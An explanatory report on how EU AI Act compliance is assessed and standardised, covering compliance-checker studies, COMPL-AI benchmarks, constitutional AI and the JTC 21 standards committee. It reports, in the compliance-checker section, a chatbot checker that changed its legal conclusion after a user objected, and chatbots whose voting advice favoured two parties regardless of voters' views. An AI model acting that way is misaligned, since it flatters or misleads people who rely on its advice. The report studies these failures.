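The mapping's only case study concerns software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The team addressed fairness in the data by balancing the examples of attacks, and stakeholder engagement by having security experts and engineers review the rules. The results list nothing under societal and environmental well-being, the heading that includes fundamental rights. This omission makes sense for software that inspects network traffic, but the case study does not show how well the mapping works for a system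 that judges people.

### Tools that derive requirements from the law

Vague law is a familiar problem for software engineers. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues of research on software and legal compliance. The most common challenge was the abstractness of regulation, reported in 96 of the 255 papers that reported a challenge.

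Some researchers now use language models to do part of the translation. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) presents a pipeline that finds the clauses that imply something about software, derives requirements from them and explains the results in plain language. Its requirements are not specific to any one system. TERE4AI, the tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated, adapts the requirements to a particular system:

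1. It reads the system's documentation and proposes facts, such as the field in which people will use the system, with a quotation to support each one.
2. A person can correct the facts, and a fixed set of rules then determines the risk level.
3. A language model drafts requirements from the articles that apply, citing the provisions behind each requirement.
4. A second language model checks the drafts and marks doubtful ones for human review.

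The researchers ran it on two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. It produced 250 requirements, and five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37. A majority rated all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear, and 36 specific to the system.

These ratings are encouraging, but they do not measure legal accuracy. The experts were not lawyers, and they compared each requirement with the provisions it cited without checking whether the tool had missed any. The tool left 38 of 44 possible facts unknown for one system and 39 for the other. Three experts considered the scan system high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. The checking model's ratings of the same sample matched the experts' majority view no more often than if it had approved everything.

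The researchers had also selected a system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, but they dropped it because journalists, not its provider, had written the documentation. A tool that relies on the provider's description cannot help much with a system like SyRI, whose risk model the Dutch state kept secret.

### Online compliance checkers

A small supplier may start with a free online checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them, most of which were questionnaires. They found that the checkers mainly help users to classify a system:

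| Provisions | Checkers that cover them, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 10 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight (9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 |
| Record-keeping, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (12 and 15) | 4 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | 3 |

The city's supplier would probably learn that its model is high-risk, but not whether its data are good enough. This is partly because a supplier can describe a system's purpose by answering a questionnaire, but assessing the data requires evidence. None of the 12 checkers visibly tested whether a user's answers made sense before producing a legal conclusion based on them.

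Tao and colleagues measured coverage and did not calculate how often the checkers were legally correct, since the right answer can depend on details of the case. They found clear errors, however. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only law enforcement use in public places. A chatbot-based checker classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its conclusion after the user objected.

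The researchers also collected 48 reports from eight questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate when facts are missing, but the reports often did not state which fact would settle the matter. Of the 220 sentences that contained words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the user no instruction.

Other researchers test whether language models can assess compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compares models' assessments with the judgements of legal experts and finds promise and limitations. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests assistants on questions about the Act. One question concerns an organisation that licenses a system, trains it further on local data and uses it under its own brand. A city that did this would need to know whether it had become a provider. But the benchmark covers the law as of 1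 May 2026, before the Omnibus, so an assistant could answer every question correctly and still tell the city that the high-risk rules began to apply in August 2026.

### COMPL-AI and its results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that researchers can compare models. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, assembled the first set of benchmarks for language models organised around the Act. They started from the six ethical principles that a recital of the Act describes, derived technical requirements from the articles and chose existing benchmarks for each. They then tested 12 models, scoring each from 0 to 1:

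| Principle | What the benchmarks measured | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Consistent answers and resistance to attacks | 0.40–0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | Whether a model repeats copyrighted books or personal data | 0.99–1.00 |
| Transparency | General abilities, awareness of its own uncertainty, admitting to being a machine, and watermarks | 0.46–0.71 |
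| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Stereotypes and unequal treatment | 0.58–0.68 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Harmful or toxic text | 0.96–0.99 |

The researchers did not measure human oversight because they considered it a matter for the whole system and the organisation using it. They also found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome), both of which an applicant needs to contest a decision.

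The near-perfect privacy scores mostly reflect weak tests. The researchers gave a model context, such as a person's name, and checked whether it produced that person's email address. They could not see most of the models' training data, so they had to guess which people and books to ask about, and they concluded that such tests were largely ineffective. In contrast, every model scored 0 on traceability because none had a built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-made.

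The fairness tests were more informative. In one, a model judged people's incomes, and the researchers measured how far its answers depended on the person's sex. In another, they compared the recommendations that a model gave to people with different protected characteristics. On these tests alone, scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. These scores show a weakness, but 0.63 does not correspond to any threshold in discrimination law.

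The overall score is a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84, and it scored 0.68 for non-discrimination. If its non-discrimination score had been 0.18, its average would have been 0.74, the same as that of Qwen1.5-72B, which scored 0.60 for non-discrimination. Under the Charter, a company cannot make up for discrimination by using polite language, so a buyer should look at the separate scores.

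Guldimann and colleagues did not turn their scores into verdicts on compliance, because no standard defined a passing score. They still concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied, mainly because the developers disclosed too little about training. Newer models have since replaced all 12, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

The COMPL-AI project now has a public leaderboard, is adding benchmarks and aims to cover more of the Act. Another tool, *VERA* (2026), can score 12 requirements with benchmarks, though its developers had enough computing power to run only five of them, on four small open-weight models. Its headline "Trust Factor" combines robustness, resistance to cyberattacks, privacy and toxicity, so a model could treat women and men differently without lowering its score.

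### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Under Article 8 of the Act, a high-risk system must meet the requirements in light of its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The city could use the same language model to translate letters, summarise caseworkers' notes and suggest which applications to investigate. A mistranslation might cause an applicant to miss an appeal deadline, a summary might omit her explanation, and a suggestion might discriminate against her. The company that trained the model cannot test for all of this, because it does not know the city's forms, staff and procedures.

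The context is clearer once a supplier builds the model into a benefits system. The supplier could take 1,000 old applications, make two copies of each, one with a typically Dutch name and one with a typically Turkish name, and run both through the system. If the system flagged 60 applications only under the Turkish name and 20 only under the Dutch name, the name would clearly be affecting the result, which would be strong evidence of direct discrimination. If the numbers were equal, the system could still discriminate through addresses or family size, which the supplier did not change.

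The Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps them show compliance. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that can spread through the many products built on a model.

Developers who follow the code must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are one of five broad categories that developers must consider when they look for other systemic risks, alongside public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. They must analyse a risk to privacy or non-discrimination in the same depth as the four named risks only if they decide that it is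 systemic. The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the named risks.

A reasonable argument for this difference is that a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever it is available, whereas discrimination depends more on how an organisation uses the model. The high-risk rules already cover many such uses. But the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes effects on fundamental rights. If fifty cities used systems built on the same biased model, an applicant could face the same disadvantage in all of them, and each city's impact assessment would examine only the effects in that city. The model's developer is best placed to find such a bias and correct it for all of them.

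### Benchmarks based on human rights

Some researchers have begun to collect evidence about rights that the code does not name. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes scenarios based on rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Nine models scored between 13.1 and 42.0, with grades from F to C−. In a related test, the researchers gave a model each scenario twice, first telling it to defend individual liberty and then to defend state authority. They counted a wide gap between the two answers as a failure, and scores ranged from 0.2 to 75.4.

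A model that argues for whichever side it is told to defend may be following instructions, so a wide gap does not prove that it disregards rights. The gap is still a warning for the city, because a supplier's instruction to "protect public money" may change how the model treats an applicant's privacy. The supplier should test the system with the exact instructions it will use.

*UDHRBench* (2026) tests models with questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and experts label the answers. The most common failure was weighing the advantages and disadvantages of acts that international law prohibits absolutely, such as torture and slavery. Training on people's ratings tends to reward balanced answers, which suits most Charter rights but not the absolute ones. The benchmark is only in English, so it does not show whether the models make the same mistake in Polish or Greek.

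*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot study in which leading models often failed to identify the human rights issues a situation raised. They did even worse at applying rules, though the researchers had used a very strict standard for a correct answer and were revising those questions. The paper suggests using such results as evidence in a fundamental rights impact assessment. The results would be most relevant if the city wanted a language model to help write its assessment, because a model that overlooks the right to housing would leave it out of the document.

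A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model can reason about rights in the situations tested, but not that it will treat people lawfully. A person who passes an exam in discrimination law may still discriminate. Tests of behaviour, such as changing the names on applications to see whether the outcome differs, are better evidence of how a model will behave in a particular use.

The number of tests also limits what a supplier can conclude. If a supplier runs 150 representative test cases and finds no violation, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 2%, because a system with that rate would pass all 150 roughly one time in twenty. In a city with 10,000 applications a year, 2% would be 200 people. A failed test is more conclusive, since a single clear case of degrading treatment is enough to show that the system needs to change.

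No benchmark of the model alone can show that an applicant has an effective remedy, because that depends on whether the city explains its decision, whether an official can reverse it, and whether the applicant can reach a court in time.

### Training a model on written principles

Instead of testing for values afterwards, a developer can write them in ordinary language and train a model to follow them. The AI company Anthropic published a method for this in December 2022, which it calls constitutional AI. It works roughly as follows:

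1. The developer writes a list of principles, or "constitution".
2. A model answers a difficult request, criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a principle.
4. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring model, and trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

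A city council can read and debate a sentence about privacy much more easily than the billions of numbers inside a model. But the last step still turns the sentence into a score. The model learns to produce whatever the scoring model rewards, and that reward is only a proxy for the principle.

In 2023, Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models. Its sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules for a DeepMind chatbot. One principle requires the model to choose the answer that most discourages torture, slavery and cruelty. This wording suits the training method, in which the model compares two answers, but it turns an absolute prohibition into a matter of degree. If both answers are unacceptable, the model must still choose one.

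The Universal Declaration is also an incomplete substitute for the Charter. It protects privacy and includes a right to an effective remedy, but it has no separate right to the protection of personal data, which Article 8 of the Charter guarantees. A European developer could easily add that right to its list, but conveying how the Court of Justice applies it would be harder, because much of the law is in the reasons for particular judgments.

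In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document in which it mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. The document keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties, and includes privacy and fair treatment among the values to weigh. This division resembles the legal distinction between absolute and qualified rights. However, nobody reviews most of a model's judgements, whereas a higher court can review the reasons a court publishes.

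### Experiments with public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. The researchers kept statements that had broad support across groups with different opinions, merged similar ones and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

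The researchers then trained one model on each version. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard benchmark, and the two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable, but weaker evidence that the model follows the public's principles, since a bias benchmark covers only some of them. The participants were also all American, and the researchers decided how to select and reword the statements.

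### Comparing models with European publics

Researchers can also ask a model the questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). If 70% of a country's respondents agree with a statement and 30% disagree, a model matches them well if it assigns a probability of about 70% to agreeing and 30% to disagreeing. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries.

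Telling the model to answer like people from a particular country moved its answers closer to theirs, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer. A supplier therefore should not assume that a model that writes good Dutch also reflects Dutch opinion.

In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler and colleagues put the statements from Germany's best-known voting advice website to several AI models. The models' answers, especially those of the larger models, agreed more with left-leaning parties. Before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority tested whether four chatbots could match voters with parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first, regardless of the voter's views.

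These two findings are compatible because the first concerns a model's own answers and the second concerns its advice to others. The Dutch result is more serious for rights because inaccurate advice could affect how people vote. The benefits model's political opinions matter less than how it treats each file, since a model with left-leaning answers could still flag innocent migrants too often.

A close match with public opinion would not show that a model respects rights either, because the Charter protects applicants born abroad even if most residents want stricter checks on them.

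## Who should make the value choices?

Some person or institution has to decide how many innocent people a city may investigate, because neither a benchmark nor an opinion survey can settle that question. European product law leaves political decisions to legislators, who write the essential requirements, and technical ones to standards bodies. For toys, it hardly matters which engineers work out the measurements.

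### How the choice reaches the supplier

The Act requires any risk that remains in the benefits model to be acceptable, and the draft risk management standard lets the provider decide what counts as acceptable. The provider therefore sets the first limit, for example that the model may flag no more than 10% of the innocent people in any group, and no one is required to consult the applicants.

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, by Gornet and Maxwell (2024) of Télécom Paris, cites a 2021 warning from Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who expected the real rule-making under the draft Act to happen in standardisation and argued that standards bodies lack the expertise to assess fundamental rights. *Inclusive AI governance*, written by Galvagna (2023) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, added that these bodies also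 seem to lack legitimacy. A committee can make up for missing expertise by inviting human rights lawyers, but the lawyers would also have no mandate to decide how much privacy an applicant should give up to save public money.

Gornet and Maxwell argue that even the choice of a measure can be political. They discuss tests by the American standards institute NIST, which compares how well face recognition works for different groups. Some of its measures compare the best and worst results, while others use an average. Suppose two benefits models wrongly flag innocent people in four groups of equal size at these rates:

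| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 3% | 9 |

The average hides how badly group D is treated, while the ratio between the worst- and best-treated groups shows it but is unstable. If a model wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 innocent people in the worst-treated group and 1 of 1,000 in the best-treated group, the ratio is 10, and one more mistake in the best-treated group halves it. A committee that makes one of these measures the standard is also deciding whether an average may hide the bad treatment of one group.

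Gornet and Maxwell would let standards define measures, vocabulary and procedures, but not choose the right definition of fairness for a particular use, set a threshold or settle a trade-off. In their view, a threshold would amount to an accepted level of discrimination, and a company that met it could call its system fair enough and stop improving it. They also worry about the CE marking, which consumers often mistake for a guarantee of quality. Some breast implants with the marking turned out to be seriously defective. An applicant might likewise assume that a public authority had approved the city's model, even though the supplier did the assessment.

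A legislature could set a maximum false positive rate without making every system below it lawful, just as drivers who keep to the speed limit can still break the law by driving carelessly. In a harmonised standard, however, a maximum would tend to protect suppliers that stay below it, because the presumption of conformity would let them expect the authorities to leave them alone.

In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) finds that standards bodies try to avoid making value choices. She interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that the AI Act's emphasis on rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver quickly. She concludes that the bodies avoid risk by writing general standards that largely repeat ethical charters and the law. Suppliers then have to make the value choices themselves.

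Gornet proposes separate standards for particular uses, which could contain precise requirements. A standard just for benefits systems, for example, would help engineers a great deal. But the more precise it became, the more political decisions its committee would make.

### The case for rights in standards

Marion Ho-Dac, a professor of private law who volunteers on France's AI standards commission, argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that standards should deal with rights. She starts from the purpose of the high-risk rules, which legislators intended to prevent violations of rights as well as injuries. A provider cannot reduce the risk of a violation without considering rights, so a standard that covers the legal requirements must also reflect those rights. She denies that this would mean legislators were abandoning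 their duty, because harmonised standards support the law and can teach engineers what the law means for their work.

The benefits model supports this argument. Leaving rights out of the risk standard would also have been a value choice. If JTC 21 had covered only injuries, the supplier could have followed every clause without considering discrimination or late rent, which are among the main reasons its model is high-risk.

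Ho-Dac accepts that the process has weaknesses, since standards bodies adopt their texts without a democratic debate and the Official Journal publishes only a reference to each standard. She therefore wants companies, small firms, researchers and civil society to take part directly. Their participation would give JTC 21 information that it lacks, as interviews with applicants would for a design team. But someone would still have to decide when, for example, a charity and a software company disagree about an acceptable error rate.

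The two sides largely agree on procedure, since Gornet and Maxwell also support standards on how to manage risks or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They disagree about what following a standard can prove. Ho-Dac believes standardisation can at least partly achieve AI based on fundamental rights, whereas Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to decide whether a system respects a right.

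### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

Two rulings by the Court of Justice make it hard to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute between an Irish building company and its supplier, the Court ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects, even though a private organisation wrote it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. The Court also stressed the Commission's control over the standard-setting process, including its duty to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

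In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that people otherwise had to buy. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On appeal, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. Gornet and Maxwell explain that Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court in the case, had gone further. She considered the Commission legally the author of these standards, which the standards bodies only prepared for it. She also thought companies had no realistic alternative to following them.

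The rulings have several consequences for a benefit applicant:

- A court that hears her case can ask the Court of Justice what a cited standard means.
- She can request the text of EN 18286, the quality management standard, because the Commission has cited it.
- Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

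Each of these rights has limits. The Court left the standards bodies' copyright intact, and it is unclear whether the Commission must publish every cited standard or only disclose it on request. Requests can take a long time. The European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) concerns a lawyer who first asked for a list of standards in May 2024 and applied again that November. Gornet and Maxwell also point out that neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. If they object, the Commission, which has already approved the text, decides the objection.

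The rulings also leave open what the public may see before a standard is final. The Commission argues that the duty to disclose covers neither drafts nor the minutes of meetings, because a draft has no legal effects until the Commission cites the finished standard. This reading is plausible because the Court relied on legal effects in both cases, but it keeps the discussions closed while experts can still easily change the text. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

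### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, published figures on the committee's members in January 2025. Euronews (2025) reported its main results, from which the last row below follows:

| Members | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Civil society | About 13 | 9% |
| Others | About 52 | 36% |
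| Total | 143 | 100% |

Almost a quarter of the members from companies and consultancies represented American companies. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

However, according to the European Commission, a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the experts.

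These results may be compatible. If the survey counted consultants as independent, doing the same with Corporate Europe Observatory's figures would put 89 of the 143 members, or 62%, outside companies. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, so the observatory wants consultants to name their clients. The Commission gave neither a separate share for each category nor a response rate, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login. The observatory's figures are therefore more informative, although they are older and come from a critic of the process.

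The number of experts a group has is also a poor measure of its influence. Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part. An expert who can attend every meeting and send a colleague to parallel ones will have more effect on a draft than one who reads it in their spare time.

EU money reduces this imbalance. Each year the Commission gives an average of €1.37 million to the consumer association ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for their work on all kinds of standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, receives €1.65 million and leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation chairs the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness and publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness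 Newsletter* (2025), which the group reviews. So industry does not control every important position. Benefit applicants, however, have no organisation of their own on the Commission's list of participants. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, probably comes closest to representing them.

People outside the committee also influence its texts. Gornet and Maxwell report that about a third of CEN's publications and nearly three quarters of CENELEC's come from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Consumer and worker associations have no official right to take part in those bodies' work, so a balanced committee in Europe could still adopt choices made by a less balanced one elsewhere.

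### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It compared JTC 21 with the Commission's own expert groups, which must follow rules on transparency and conflicts of interest.

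The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had denied responsibility for the content of standards and for how the bodies produce them, which she found hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

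In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and reviewing the result, but not for drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission said it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that complied with the law.

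The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards shows how hard it is to separate technical content from law. It requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but also to avoid interpreting legal requirements. A committee can meet both criteria when it specifies how to record the date of each score. For discrimination, it would have to choose between them, because stating the largest acceptable gap between groups interprets the law, and omitting it leaves the supplier to choose one.

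The Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups, arguing that its rules on conflicts of interest would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weak reason not to publish affiliations, since a Microsoft engineer can contribute just as much if the public knows where she works. The Commission also argued that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It had told the observatory in August 2025 that the department responsible did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations, although several officials can log in to the committee's folders.

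In April 2026 Anjinho praised the reply but thought the questions about transparency were still unresolved. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

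The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

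The decision clears the Commission of running the existing system badly, but it does not show that the system gives value choices to the right people. There is also still little evidence about the Commission's reviews, because it had cited only the quality management standard when Anjinho decided. The risk management standard will be a harder test, because the Commission will have to decide whether a standard that sets no limits on risk adequately covers the law.

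### Other ways to divide the decision

Critics and institutions have suggested or begun several remedies, each with different strengths:

| Remedy | Expertise | Speed | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights | Can add knowledge of rights | Can fit into the present timetable | Hardly changes |
| Common specifications | Adds public lawyers and researchers, may lose industry's knowledge | Slow if the work starts from nothing | Grows, because a public institution answers for the text |
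| Disclosure | Uses local knowledge, if local people understand the figures | Committees need not agree on limits | Depends on who uses the information |
| Reform of standardisation | Could bring in more outsiders | Probably too slow for the first AI standards | Could make openness compulsory |
| Court decisions afterwards | Strong on rights, weaker on statistics | Slow for the person harmed | Judges are independent of voters but must give reasons |

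CEN and CENELEC made an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in January 2026. The Commission had already asked for fundamental rights expertise in a 2022 draft of its request. FRA is a useful adviser because it has interviewed providers and deployers and knows which rights they tend to overlook. But JTC 21 had already finished a version of its risk management draft in December 2025, and national standards organisations still cast the votes.

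Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may write common specifications, its own technical rules, if harmonised standards are missing or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following harmonised standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was also considering guidance to fill gaps. Parliament can question the Commission about its specifications, and anyone can read them for free. However, officials would still write them, and if the Commission set a maximum false positive rate for every benefits office in Europe, it would know as little about each city as JTC 21 does.

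Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) describe three pathways for standards bodies, which could answer the hard moral questions themselves, follow existing consensus, or require companies to disclose what other people need to know to answer those questions. They prefer the third, "ethical disclosure by default". The risk management draft resembles the consensus pathway, since it defines acceptable risk by society's current values. For the benefits model, a standard could require every supplier to report the share of innocent people flagged in each group, the overpayments missed and the results under several definitions of fairness. The city's elected council could then compare offers and set a limit for its own residents.

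With disclosure, engineers don't have to make a political decision, and a fixed list of figures would stop suppliers from reporting only the flattering ones. But disclosure alone prohibits nothing. A council might ignore the figures or, as in Amsterdam, hear about the system only shortly before the pilot. Neighbouring cities might also set very different limits, so an applicant's protection would depend on where she lives. The Charter only partly prevents such differences.

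An October 2026 proposal to reform European standardisation gives legislators a chance to change the rules behind many of these complaints. They could, for example, require standards bodies to publish minutes and experts' affiliations, which the Commission now treats as internal matters of private organisations. They would also have to consider how the bodies would fund their work if they could sell fewer documents. If the reform takes about three years to become law, as the draft Act did, it will arrive in late 2029, long after the high-risk rules begin to apply to benefits models, though legislators can act faster when a deadline is close.

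Courts have the clearest authority to decide whether a system violates a right. They hear both sides, give reasons and can correct one another. But the SyRI judgment came only after the state had used the system on people, and it gave other cities no figure to follow. Courts also need evidence, which the state withheld in that case, so compulsory disclosure would make judicial review more useful. A judge could examine the error rates the council accepted, the alternatives it rejected and its reasons, and overrule the council if it had allowed more harm than the law permits.
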